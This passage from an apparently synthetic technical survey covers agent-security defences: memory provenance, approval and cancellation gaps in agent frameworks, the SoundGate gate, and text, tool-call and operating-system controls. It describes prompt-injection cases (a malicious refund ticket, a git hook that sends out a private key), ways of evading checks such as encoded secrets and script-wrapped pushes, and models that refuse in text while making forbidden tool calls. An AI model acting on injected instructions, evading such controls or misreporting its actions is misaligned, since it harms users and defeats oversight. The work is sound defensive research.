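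Rebuilding memory from the full history every three updates worked better. Averaged over the three domains, unauthorised actions fell from 27.7% to 4.3%, while legitimate actions rose from 94.5% to 96.0%. Rebuilding used up to three times as many input tokens and required the harness to keep the original history. The benefit could be short-lived. In one purchasing test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came last, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it.

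### Tracking where a memory came from

Recording where text came from can stop an agent from treating a stranger's text as the user's approval. But a summary may keep the content and lose its source. For example, an agent might read a web page that recommends a procedure, then store the procedure as the user's normal way of working. In a later session, nothing in the stored text would show that it came from a web page.

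Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, propose a memory system that keeps the source in separate fields that the summarising model cannot edit. If a claim *q* in memory depends on several sources, it has no more authority than the least trusted one:

authority(*q*) ≤ the lowest authority among the sources of *q*.

Before each tool call, a gate written in ordinary code finds the memories that support the call's arguments and compares their authority with the risk of the action. A memory drawn from external content is enough to support a read. Purchases, credential changes and other actions with outside effects need a recorded confirmation from the user for the same target. If the gate can't determine which of several memories supports an argument, it uses the least trusted one.

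In one test with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, 93.3% of attacks succeeded without a defence. With the full system, none succeeded, and every confirmed legitimate action still went ahead. These perfect scores follow largely from the set-up, because the gate checks for a recorded confirmation, which the legitimate actions had and the attacks lacked. The test showed that the gate worked as designed, but it did not measure how often real records would be complete and correct.

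Further tests with damaged records are more informative. When 20% of the provenance was missing, the gate still stopped every attack, but the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81.4%. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When 10% of risky actions were labelled as less risky than they were, 11.2% of attacks succeeded.

Putting the source in the text of a memory was much less reliable than checking it in code. Without the gate, memories with readable notes about their sources still allowed 97% and 100% of attacks in two synthetic tests. In Han's study, marking memory as unverified reduced the breach rate to 4.4%, which seems to conflict with this result. But Han's note also explicitly barred the agent from using the memory as authorisation, and the study used much more capable models. Adding such a note is an easy improvement for an agent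 that already has a memory, though Han did not test whether it also makes agents ignore genuine approvals.

A memory can cite the right person for a permission and still record the permission wrongly. Cerruti and colleagues tested a filter that kept a permission only if every source it cited came from someone entitled to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague without that authority. Some false permissions passed the filter because the memory named the right manager but misstated what that manager had allowed, or left out a later withdrawal. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes a similar trade-off in retrieval, where heavy penalties for untrusted sources can also exclude legitimate evidence.

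Provenance also has to carry over when an agent derives one memory from another. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs each entry and records which earlier entries influenced it, so that content derived from an untrusted source stays untrusted. In the paper's tests, this was the only setup that stopped all three kinds of memory attack. However, the protection holds only while the estimated influence at each step stays above a set threshold. If the system underestimates one link, untrusted content could lose its label and later support a sensitive action.

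Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a false memory can cause an action without providing any evidence for it. A complete history would help an investigator find the memory behind a bad decision, but it would not make the memory true. The history also needs protection, because anyone who can alter it can make an untrusted entry look like the user's own. Their survey of 71 works found little reporting of records that reveal tampering.

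## Approval and stop controls in six agent frameworks

A permission record that code checks before every tool call can stop an agent from acting on a false memory, but only if the harness waits when the record requires a person's decision. Many developers get this waiting behavior from an agent framework, a software library that supplies the agent loop, saves the agent's progress and lets people pause, resume or cancel a run. These controls can fail even when the model follows its instructions and the user makes the right decision.

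People who operate agents are likely to read four promises into the controls:

- An action that needs approval waits until somebody decides.
- A rejected action never happens.
- Resuming a run doesn't repeat actions it has already completed.
- Once the framework reports a cancellation or a timeout, the run has no further effects.

A suite of small test programs from July 2026 checks these promises on LangGraph in Python, LangGraph in JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. All six break at least one promise.

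### A pause that holds only one branch

Suppose an agent has to release a new version of a program and email customers about it. The developer requires approval for the release, and the agent does the two jobs in parallel branches of a LangGraph workflow.

1. Both branches start in the same step of the workflow.
2. The first branch asks for approval, and LangGraph suspends it.
3. The second branch sends the email.
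4. LangGraph returns control to the surrounding program, which can now pass on a manager's answer.
5. The manager rejects the release. It doesn't go ahead, but customers have already received the announcement.

The email goes out before LangGraph can accept the manager's answer, so a faster answer would not have helped. In tests, varying the pause from zero to two seconds made no difference, and the parallel action ran every time.

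An action's step predicts whether it runs during an approval pause. The suite generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with three to eight nodes (units of work) and one approval request. All 577 actions in the same step as the request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the request on its own branch.

It is debatable whether this is a bug. LangChain, which develops LangGraph, writes in its documentation that interrupts "pause graph execution", which a developer could easily take to mean that the whole workflow pauses. But parallel branches exist so that one can continue while another waits, and the release itself did wait for approval. A developer who wanted the announcement to depend on the release could have put it after the release on the same branch.

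That defence is weaker when the model chooses the actions. In the OpenAI SDK, a model can request several tool calls in one turn. If only one of them needs approval, the others run without waiting for it, and no developer has had a chance to decide which calls should depend on others. Parallel calls bypassed one of EvoSafeHarness's limits in a similar way.

### Actions that happen twice

A node in a LangGraph workflow might reserve a hotel room and then ask the user to approve a flight. When the user answers, LangGraph restarts the node from the beginning, so the node reserves a second room.

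LangChain documents this behaviour and advises developers to put such actions after the approval request, move them to a separate node, or make them idempotent, so that repeating them has no further effect. In a LangChain forum thread, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer complained that splitting nodes feels like "ceremony forced by the runtime". The developer had found an internal flag that marks a resumed run, but it also turns on during automatic retries, so it can't reliably show that a person has answered.

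LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and the OpenAI SDK passed the July resume test because they save and reuse completed work. LlamaIndex does this only for finished steps. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), a companion set of tests, notes that LlamaIndex tells developers to make any work that comes before a wait in the same step safe to repeat. A developer who moves a workflow from one framework to another can therefore introduce duplicate payments without changing the logic or seeing an error.

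Khan found that LangGraph 1.2.9 did not repeat finished tasks after an approval, but did repeat some recorded work after the process crashed. According to CrewAI's documentation, restoring a saved run will not redo completed work, but version 1.15.2 ran completed methods again and repeated their outside effects.

A single approval can also authorise the same action several times. When Khan had several processes deliver one approval at once, every process carried out the action in 36 of 40 test configurations. Two machines duplicated the action in all ten attempts. This could happen if a user clicks "approve" twice and different servers handle the clicks. The proposed fix makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before acting, so that one succeeds and the others stop.

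### Actions that arrive after a stop

Whether cancellation works can depend on how a programmer wrote the tool. Python can interrupt an asynchronous tool because the tool hands back control while it waits for something, such as a reply from a website. It can't easily interrupt a tool running on a separate worker thread, so the framework may show the run as stopped while that thread goes on to send an email or make a payment.

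All five Python frameworks let an action from a worker thread take effect after cancellation, but LangGraph, Microsoft's framework and the OpenAI SDK stopped asynchronous tools cleanly. In JavaScript, LangGraph acknowledged the cancellation of an asynchronous tool, but the tool's action still went ahead because the language has no way to interrupt an asynchronous operation from outside. *Airlock* (2026), which reviews controls in agent frameworks, reports that AutoGen, an older Microsoft framework, also cancels asynchronous tools but lets synchronous ones finish.

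These failures differ from Summer Yue's experience with OpenClaw, where her first orders to stop were messages that the model could ignore. A cancel button should be more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model, but it may stop only the part of the program that was waiting for the tool and leave the tool itself running.

Timeouts varied more than cancellations. LangGraph in Python and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so the tests imposed one externally, and actions still took effect after the deadline. LlamaIndex passed the timeout test. The OpenAI SDK rejects timeouts on synchronous tools, where they wouldn't work. CrewAI reports timeouts accurately, but only after the late tool has finished, so the deadline doesn't stop the action.

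The table gives the July results.

| Framework | Parallel action runs during an approval pause | Completed action repeats on resume | Action takes effect after cancellation | Action takes effect after a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, Python | Yes | Yes | Worker threads only | Yes |
| LangGraph, JavaScript | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads; asynchronous tools not tested | No |
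| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Worker threads only | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Worker threads only | No |
| CrewAI | No approval gate before execution | Not tested | Yes, on worker threads; asynchronous tools not tested | Yes, and the error comes afterwards |

CrewAI has no result for the approval test because the test applies only to frameworks that offer to pause for approval before running a tool, and CrewAI's human review happens after the tool has run. This makes its review unsuitable for irreversible actions.

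The suite also tested Temporal, a system for running long workflows reliably. Temporal passed the resume test because it records each finished action and returns the saved result instead of repeating the action. It still let a parallel action run during an approval wait, though its documentation doesn't guarantee that waiting on one branch will pause another. Actions also took effect after a timeout, and after cancellation unless the tool regularly checked in with Temporal. Moving an agent to Temporal would therefore solve only the problem of repeated actions.

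### Why the tests contain no model

Each test program replaces the model with a fixed script. For example, the approval test always produces two parallel actions, runs them through the real framework and logs when each one takes effect. Violations are defined in advance, and in this test one occurs if the parallel action appears in the log before anyone has made a decision. Every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

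Scripted tests are a good way to find gaps in orchestration. A test with a live model might pass only because the model happened to make one call at a time. The script removes that luck, so a failure clearly comes from the framework. The tests are also small enough for a company to rerun whenever it upgrades.

They cover only the situations someone thought to script. Developers can cover more by stopping the agent at every stage of its work. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends stopping it before a request goes out, halfway through a response, during a tool call, during the wait before a retry, and while an approval request is open. It suggests repeating the approval case 30 times, because some faults appear only when two events happen in a particular order. One fault it lists is an approval request that stays on the screen after a stop, so that the agent still carries out the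 step if the user clicks "allow".

### How often models trigger the gap

Scripted tests can show that a gap exists, but not how often an agent will reach it. To estimate that, the July work ran each of ten tasks 100 times per model. Each task offered one consequential tool and two harmless lookup tools, and the work counted how often a model requested the consequential action in the same turn as a lookup.

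A second experiment connected live models to LangGraph for 300 runs each, using three of the tasks most likely to produce parallel calls. A third experiment put a malicious instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket.

| Model | Parallel request in the ten tasks | Action ran during the pause in live runs | Parallel request after the malicious ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 | 95 of 100 |
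| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 | 19 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 | 7 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not tested | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek (two versions) | 0% | 0 of 300 | Not tested |

Of the 1,200 live runs, 215 leaked. Every time a model made the parallel request, the consequential action ran before anyone could reject it.

That perfect correspondence arises because the test workflow put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on the other, an arrangement already shown to be unsafe in the random workflows. If the developer had put both on the same branch, LangGraph would have held the action. The 215 leaks therefore mainly reflect how often models made parallel requests. They don't estimate how often a refund would go through without approval if the approval request were attached to the refund itself.

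A harmless lookup that runs in parallel while a refund waits for approval is rarely a problem. It is more worrying when the agent requests two consequential actions in one turn and only one of them has an approval request.

Ordinary tasks rarely produced either pattern. On the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, GPT-4o and Claude made 71 sets of calls that included a consequential action, and none of these also included a harmless lookup. Claude always made its changes one at a time, while GPT-4o combined two or more changes in 9 of its 52 sets. The frameworks would not have held a parallel action, but the models seldom requested one on these tasks.

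A change of task can expose a latent gap. On five tasks that each needed two independent actions, such as merging code and announcing it, GPT-4o requested both in the same turn in all 500 runs. These tasks were chosen because they needed two actions, so the result doesn't show how often GPT-4o does this across tasks in general. But such tasks aren't unusual. In τ-bench, the reference solutions for 45 of the 115 retail tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks contain at least two changes.

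Low rates can also be misleading. Through a shared service called OpenRouter, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama almost never made parallel requests. They made none in 90 trials even when the consequential tool was removed and only harmless lookups remained, which suggests that caution did not explain their low rates. Llama's rate rose to 8% when it ran through another provider. A company could therefore open the gap by switching models or model providers, without changing its approval code. GPT-4o, which caused most of the leaks, dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about the best current models.

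Public bug reports provide some evidence of these failures in real use. A search of the frameworks' issue trackers found 13 incidents that directly involved them: five with parallel approvals, six with repeated work and two with cancellation. The incidents came from the trackers for LangGraph, LangGraph's JavaScript version and LlamaIndex. In one incident, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out.

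The five reports on parallel approvals concern approval requests that LangGraph mixed up or ran again. None describes an action that went ahead while the user was still deciding, though a user might never notice that an action happened before they rejected it. The incidents support the findings on repeats and cancellation better than the finding on parallel actions. They can't show how often these problems occur because nobody knows how many runs had no problem.

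### SoundGate: a check outside the framework

A framework that runs consequential actions in parallel has three options when one of them needs approval. It can make the others wait, which is slower. It can let them run while approval is pending. Or it can send every action through a separate check that keeps its own record of what has been approved. SoundGate, released with the July tests, takes the third approach.

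SoundGate is a small program that runs outside the agent framework. The developer puts a wrapper of about 20 lines around each tool that can have an outside effect. Before acting, the wrapper sends SoundGate the identity of the run, a key that identifies the action, and whether it needs approval. SoundGate applies four rules in this order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
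3. If someone has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until someone decides.

It releases anything else immediately. A worker thread can keep running after cancellation, but the first rule prevents it from sending its email. The second rule prevents a restarted LangGraph node from reserving the hotel room again.

SoundGate blocked every violation found in the six frameworks when the runs were repeated with it, and none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. But it has no rule that holds every action while a run is paused. In the release example, it would hold the customer email only if the developer had marked the email as needing approval. A developer who knew to do that could also put an approval request inside the email tool in LangGraph. SoundGate has a clearer advantage with repeated and late actions, where the developer would otherwise have to rely on how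 each framework and programming language behaves.

If the wrapper creates a new key for each attempt, SoundGate can't detect a repeat. If two different actions share a key, it refuses the second, so a key based only on an order number would block a second, legitimate partial refund on the same order. Refusing repeated keys also means that if a wrapper crashes after SoundGate releases an action but before carrying it out, a retry with the same key will fail. For payments, losing an action is usually better than doing it twice, but somebody still has to notice that it never happened.

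### What the proofs cover

Verification focused on SoundGate's decision logic. A proof in Verus, a verification tool for Rust programs, covers requests that arrive one at a time. A model checker then searched every possible order of events for up to 12 separate actions, covering almost 75 million states, and found no violation. Another proof extends the result to any number of runs and actions.

These three results concern a mathematical model of SoundGate. Two further checks connect the model to the real code. One ran the code through every possible ordering of two competing threads in three small scenarios. The other compared the code with the model over 12 million random operations and found no differences. This is strong evidence that the two match, but it isn't a proof. The proofs also don't cover the network connection, the operating system or the optional system for running several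 copies of SoundGate.

The work found two bugs. In one, an agent could submit an action for approval, then submit it again marked as not needing approval. SoundGate released it, and a later approval could release it again. Ordinary tests might well have missed this, because each request looks valid by itself.

### Cost and remaining gaps

SoundGate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write on τ-bench's retail tasks, where a typical conversation lasted about 37 seconds. All 20 writes went through. The test approved every action automatically, so it didn't include the time a person would take to decide. Also, 20 conversations are too few to rule out a modest drop in task success.

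A company that wants SoundGate's record to survive a crash has to save each decision to disk before acting on it. On the test computer, saving took a median of about 7 to 11 milliseconds, a small delay for an email or a payment. Finding every tool that needs a wrapper is likely to take much more effort than running the gate.

SoundGate's guarantee depends on complete mediation, which means SoundGate must check every action. If a developer forgets to wrap one tool, that tool can act without permission. The same can happen if a model invents a tool name and the harness passes it to an unwrapped general-purpose function. Operating system restrictions can block some of these routes, including direct network connections.

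SoundGate can't recall a payment request it has already released, even if the action is wrapped. It can require approval for each stage of a wrapped action, such as reserving money on a card and then collecting it. But if someone approves the reservation and rejects the collection, another system has to release the reserved money.

An approval can become outdated while the agent waits. LangChain advises developers to check prices, stock and policies again after a long pause. SoundGate doesn't recheck them, and it doesn't check whether an action is wise or came from a prompt injection. If a tired user approves the malicious refund, SoundGate will release it, so Kim and colleagues' warning about frequent approval prompts still applies.

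If SoundGate stops working, the wrappers block the actions they control. This is sensible for irreversible actions, but a fault in one small program can then stop all of an agent's consequential work. An action can also wait indefinitely if nobody answers the approval request. The July tests include an optional timer that rejects unanswered requests, but developers have to add it themselves.

### What the maintainers have changed

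LangGraph's developers were already working on some of these problems. In January 2026 they closed three bugs in the handling of parallel approval requests. In July they still had an open issue about nodes with two requests. Answering one made the node run again because LangGraph didn't store a separate identity for each request.

LangGraph 1.2.20, released on 5 November, gives each request its own identifier, according to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026). It also adds a strict mode that refuses outdated answers. The release appears to fix the cause named in the issue. It isn't clear whether strict mode would also stop two servers from using the same approval at once, since both answers could look current when they arrive.

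LangChain has also changed its ready-made approval component, which can now pause separately for each tool call that needs approval. This should make it easier to match each decision to the right action. The component still groups requests together by default, but LangChain plans to switch to separate pauses in its next major release. Separate pauses don't make a parallel action wait if it has no approval request of its own, and no LangGraph release between 3 and 20 November fixes this.

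LangChain seems to treat node restarts as intended behavior, since its documentation still presents them as a rule for developers to plan around. A separate fault in crash recovery looks more like a bug. Khan reported that LangGraph could save two parts of its progress in the wrong order, so an action might or might not repeat after a crash, depending on the computer. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate action, and by July there were three proposed fixes.

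CrewAI's built-in human review comes after the action, but developers can add their own approval gate before it. *Airlock* reports that version 1.15.28 can run a developer's own check before each tool call, though some errors in that check let the call go ahead.

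## Adding controls to a finished agent: text, tool calls and the operating system

SoundGate attaches to an agent's tools, as do the versions of CaMeL, DRIFT and Progent that Li and colleagues adapted for their benchmark. A developer with a finished agent could also attach a control to the text the model writes or to the operating system underneath the agent. Where the control attaches determines which events it can stop and how much information it has about the reason for each one. Three systems from 2026 cover these positions. RAIL Guard can evaluate text, FORGE checks tool calls, and Kairos checks every file change and network request that leaves the agent's environment.

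### Text: RAIL Guard

Checking text is the easiest control to add to a finished agent because the developer needs only the model's output. It works only if the text is a good guide to what the agent will do.

*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios involving finance, health records, email, files and databases, and system administration. Four models attempted every scenario under four conditions, giving 1,600 runs per condition. The first condition had no guardrail. In the second, an evaluator judged the model's text and could stop the tool call on that basis. In the third, the evaluator judged the proposed call itself, along with the user's request and the agent's stated reasoning. The fourth also let the agent revise its plan after a block. The table shows how often the agents carried out an unsafe tool call.

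| Condition | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Text check | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Call check | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Call check with revision | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% |

On average, the text check did almost as well as the call check, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.744). But more than half of the text check's benefit came from Claude. For the other three models together, the text check reduced unsafe calls only from 11.5% to 10.0%, while the call check reduced them to 8.0%.

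Every rate for a single model is a multiple of 0.4%, so each is probably calculated from 250 of the 400 scenarios, presumably those with an unsafe action to avoid. If so, Claude made 20 unsafe calls without a guardrail, 6 with the text check and 17 with the call check. The counts are small, but the drop from 20 to 6 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Verma and colleagues attribute it to Claude's refusals. When Claude refuses in text, it usually makes no tool call either, whereas the other models' text was a poor guide to what they would do. This explanation seems incomplete, because a refusal without a tool call leaves the check nothing to stop. A model refused in text but made an unsafe call anyway in only one of the 1,600 runs without a guardrail. The check must have reacted to something other than outright refusals, perhaps passages in which Claude described a risk before going ahead.

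*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found many more contradictions between words and actions. It tested six models in regulated fields such as medicine and finance, and all six sometimes refused a request in text while calling a forbidden tool. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the model to verify that each action was authorised. The two studies disagree partly because they count differently. *Mind the GAP* scored the final message, after all the tool calls, so it would count a model that opened patient records and then declined to discuss them, even though a check on that message would find only a proper refusal.

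Better text doesn't imply safer actions either. GPT-5.3 failed Verma and colleagues' separate test of ordinary written answers less often than GPT-5.2 (9.4% compared with 17.0%), but it made unsafe tool calls about twice as often. The researchers suggest that its training for coding makes it more likely to call tools of any kind.

The guardrails appeared to interfere little with legitimate work, raising false alarms in about 2% of runs. The task completion rate is less clear, because the paper's text gives about 70% and a figure caption gives 34% to 38%, but both show little change between conditions. System administration was the hardest area, where even the call check with revision reduced unsafe calls only from 21.5% to 16.5%.

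### Tool calls: FORGE

RAIL Guard's call check relies on a model's judgement. FORGE instead applies fixed rules to its record of what may have influenced each call. Labels on the whole context can block too much legitimate work, so for AgentDojo Palumbo and colleagues wrote a policy that also examines where each argument came from. One of its rules covers destinations:

Deny(*a*) if Sink(*a*) and Tainted(*a*) and *a* has a destination *v* that is not Anchored(*v*).

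A sink is an action that can send something out. A destination is anchored if it appears in the user's request or in the operator's records. In the vendor document example, the summary email is tainted, but FORGE allows it if the user gave the address in the request. An attacker's address that appears only in the document is not anchored, so FORGE blocks an email to it.

Other rules allow an effect, such as a deletion, only if the user asked for that kind of effect on that particular target. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the request contains no file name to match, so FORGE finds the largest file in the tool's listing and compares it with the agent's choice. An early version of this rule let the agent delete the right file, list the folder again, and then delete the next file, which was now the largest. A second rule closes this loophole by refusing the deletion if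 any listing in the context points to a different file.

The table gives the AgentDojo results with GPT-4o, averaged over five sweeps of 949 attacks. In every row, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a defence and adds little overhead.

| Added guardrail | Attack success rate | Utility without attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
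| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| List of permitted tools, chosen by an LLM | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, labels on the whole context | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, origin of each argument | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

Checking individual arguments nearly doubled utility, but utility was still about 21 points lower than with the repeated request alone. A simple list of tools kept more utility than FORGE and let through 3.1% of attacks, so FORGE is a better choice only where a successful attack would be very damaging.

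AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even if the agent only attempts the attacker's calls. If attacks that FORGE fully blocked are not counted as successes, the attack success rate with FORGE's argument policy was 0.2% (10 of 4,745 attacks). All ten came from one task, in which the attacker wants the agent to recommend a particular hotel. The agent did this in its final answer, so there was no tool call for FORGE to check.

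FORGE needs hooks inside the agent's code. Palumbo and colleagues wrap the functions that call the model and run tools, as well as the web-request functions of two common Python libraries. The model wrapper records every message in the model's history as a possible influence on the reply. The tool wrapper pauses each call until FORGE has decided. They have done this for several frameworks, including LangChain and Google's Agent Development Kit, but a developer who uses another framework has to find the equivalent functions. The median pause is less than a millisecond on customer-service tasks.

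Someone also has to write the rules, and an LLM given that job can make mistakes. Palumbo and colleagues had an LLM translate an airline's written policy into rules five times and tested each version on 15 held-out runs. Two versions succeeded in all 15, but the worst succeeded in only 10. It blocked legitimate cancellations because the LLM had turned one of several grounds for cancelling into a requirement for every cancellation. The recorded runs used to check the translation contained no cancellation that the policy should have allowed, so the check did not reveal the mistake.

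FORGE covers only the functions it wraps, which excludes raw network connections and direct input or output from the agent's code. In a deployment for GitHub Copilot Chat, FORGE blocks the agent from pushing code to a shared repository until security scanners have passed every edit. The rule detects a push by the words "git push" in a terminal command. It would presumably miss a push made from inside a script, because the command would name only the script.

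### The operating system: Kairos

A push has to leave the computer over the network, whatever started it. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) place their control at the point of exit. They run an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine with only three connections to the outside: a project folder, a network proxy and a terminal. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts all reach the folder as ordinary file operations and the proxy as ordinary web requests. By contrast, *Agent-Warden* (2026) warns that a log kept at the level of the agent's software may omit what scripts, compiled programs and child processes do.

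This gives Kairos complete mediation without cooperation from the agent, so it also works with closed-source products. The developer moves the finished agent into an environment that already checks every exit, which addresses Anderson's doubt that developers could retrofit security.

The harder problem is deciding what to let through. Suppose an online guide tells a coding agent to install a git hook, which is a script that runs automatically at every commit. Many projects use such hooks legitimately, so Kairos postpones the decision:

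1. The agent writes the hook. The write comes from an untrusted source, so Kairos puts it in a temporary copy of the project folder.
2. The agent carries on as if the write had succeeded.
3. The agent commits some code, the hook runs, and it tries to send the user's private key to a stranger.
4. Kairos refuses that request.
5. An LLM reviews the whole sequence and discards the hook, which never reaches the real folder.

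For each effect *e*, the policy's decision is:

- refuse, if one of the operator's rules forbids *e*;
- release, if the values that steer *e* come from trusted sources and its destination may receive the data it carries;
- defer, otherwise.

The values that steer an email, for example, include its recipient but not its whole text. The LLM, which Hempel and colleagues call the decision oracle, rules only on deferred effects and cannot overturn a refusal. A person can also do this job. Kairos can hold a web request that changes something and give the agent a stand-in reply. It can't do this for a request that fetches a page, because the agent needs the contents, so the oracle has to decide before that request goes out.

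Postponing a decision can leave the agent with false information about what happened. If the oracle discards an effect, Kairos can restore the files but not the agent's context, which may still contain the stand-in reply. Kairos therefore notifies the agent that the effect did not happen.

### Why Kairos can only approximate provenance and intent

Kairos has a record of what entered the virtual machine and what came out, but none of what the model did in between. It keeps a list *T* of values the agent received from trusted sources, and treats a value *x* as trusted if

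norm(*x*) = norm(*t*) for some *t* in *T*,

where norm removes spaces and differences in capital letters. This can go wrong in several ways. If the agent rewrites a trusted value in another format, the match fails and Kairos defers a legitimate action. If an attacker's value happens to be identical to a trusted one, Kairos accepts it. The most serious failure involves secrets, which Kairos also finds by matching text. An agent that encoded a password before sending it could get it past that check.

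Hempel and colleagues assume that a hijacked agent doesn't disguise data in this way. If it does, they guarantee that every effect passes through Kairos before it becomes irreversible, but not that Kairos makes the right decision. They also let traffic to the model provider pass freely, since the agent can't work without it.

FORGE also matches text when it looks for an address in the user's request, but it has the tool's name, the role of each argument and the messages the model had read as well. At the operating system level, the same action may be only a web request containing some data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this a semantic gap, in which people express a policy at one level and have to enforce it at another. Kairos has no direct record of a request's purpose, so the oracle has to infer it from the user's task and the earlier effects.

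### Security, utility and delay

The table gives Hempel and colleagues' AgentDojo results with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model. The strict version of Kairos has no oracle and refuses everything the policy would have deferred.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility without attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
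| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, strict | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |

The strict version, which used the policy alone, stopped nearly all the attacks. Without the missing information, however, it also made the agent fail half of the legitimate tasks it could otherwise complete. Deferring decisions to the oracle recovered this utility with no measurable loss of security.

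Kairos had more difficulty with the more open-ended tasks in AgentDyn, where it reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7% but also lowered utility under attack from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks that had to continue past one held action kept 90% of their utility, while those with two or more kept only 62%. When an attacker adapted its injections to Kairos over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's.

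However, Hempel and colleagues did not measure any of these scores at the operating system. The benchmarks simulate their tools, so no real files change and no real requests go out. The researchers instead connected Kairos to the benchmarks' named tool calls and specified in its policy which tools were reversible and which argument held the destination. Kairos therefore had information it would lack in a real deployment. The scores are good evidence for deferring decisions, but they don't show that Kairos would be as accurate with only files and web requests as input.

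In measurements on the real system, Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.15 milliseconds to each web request, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond. The oracle's reviews increased the number of tokens by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack.

### Coverage against information

In general, a control placed further from the model should miss fewer of the ways an agent can cause an effect, but it should also have less information about why the agent proposed the action. In the PocketOS deletion, for example, a text check would have had only what the agent wrote before acting. FORGE, with a wrapper around the terminal tool, would have had the full command and a record that the agent had read the file containing the token. If the agent had put the request inside a script, FORGE could have missed it, but Kairos would still have received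 it. Unless the operator's policy had cleared the request, Kairos would have held it, and the oracle would then have had to work out whether a task in a staging environment called for deleting a storage volume.

The results for RAIL Guard, FORGE and Kairos support parts of this trade-off, but they can't be ranked directly because the experiments used different models and attacks, and Kairos's scores came from tool calls. Of the three studies, only RAIL Guard compared two positions. Checking the tool call worked better than checking the text for three of its four models, as expected. But the tool-call check also received the user's request and the agent's reasoning, so moving the check outward didn't have to mean losing information.

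A control placed further out covers more routes to files and networks, but it doesn't stop an agent from misleading the user in its reply. FORGE's remaining failures show this limit. Recommending the attacker's hotel was a harm in the text itself, which a control on actions doesn't catch. Hempel and colleagues likewise exclude harm done by an agent's reply alone.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by comparing several positions for the controls on the same 190 recorded coding sessions. The sessions covered 38 rules from real projects, such as running the tests before committing code, and 114 of them contained a violation. The violations were split equally between direct tool calls, actions inside a script, and actions hidden in a file that looked harmless. The table shows how many violations ended with the agent complying with the rule.

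| Control | Position | Violations after which the agent complied |
|---|---|---|
| LLM filter | Tool calls | 44 of 114 |
| Fixed patterns | Tool calls | 38 of 114 |
| FIDES (information flow control) | Tool calls | 41 of 114 |
| ActPlane without explanations | Operating system | 27 of 114 |
| ActPlane | Operating system | 86 of 114 |

The three controls on tool calls detected only 34% to 40% of violations, not much more than the share that were direct. They detected almost none of the hidden ones. ActPlane, which enforces rules in the Linux kernel, detected 77.2%. These results strongly support the claim about routes, but Zheng and colleagues chose the mix of violations, so the figures don't show how often agents act through scripts in practice.

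Without explanations, the operating-system controls detected 75.4% of violations, but the agent went on to comply after only 31.4% of those detections, because it received a generic refusal that didn't say which rule it had broken. With explanations, it complied after 97.7% of detections. The operating-system controls caught about twice as many violations as the tool-level ones, but without explanations they led to fewer good outcomes than any of the tool-level controls.

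Explanations also have a drawback. ActPlane interfered with 18 of the 76 sessions that had broken no rule, compared with 1 for the version without explanations. Nearly all of these errors came from overly broad rules. Clear explanations probably make agents more likely to obey mistaken rules, too.

Controls in the operating system also miss some unsafe outcomes. Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 361 workplace safety tasks and found that it stopped 78 of 106 unsafe outcomes. The other 28 included harmful chat messages, harmful file contents, and changes inside a separate service such as a database, where ActPlane had no hook. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it.

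### Changes that recover the missing information

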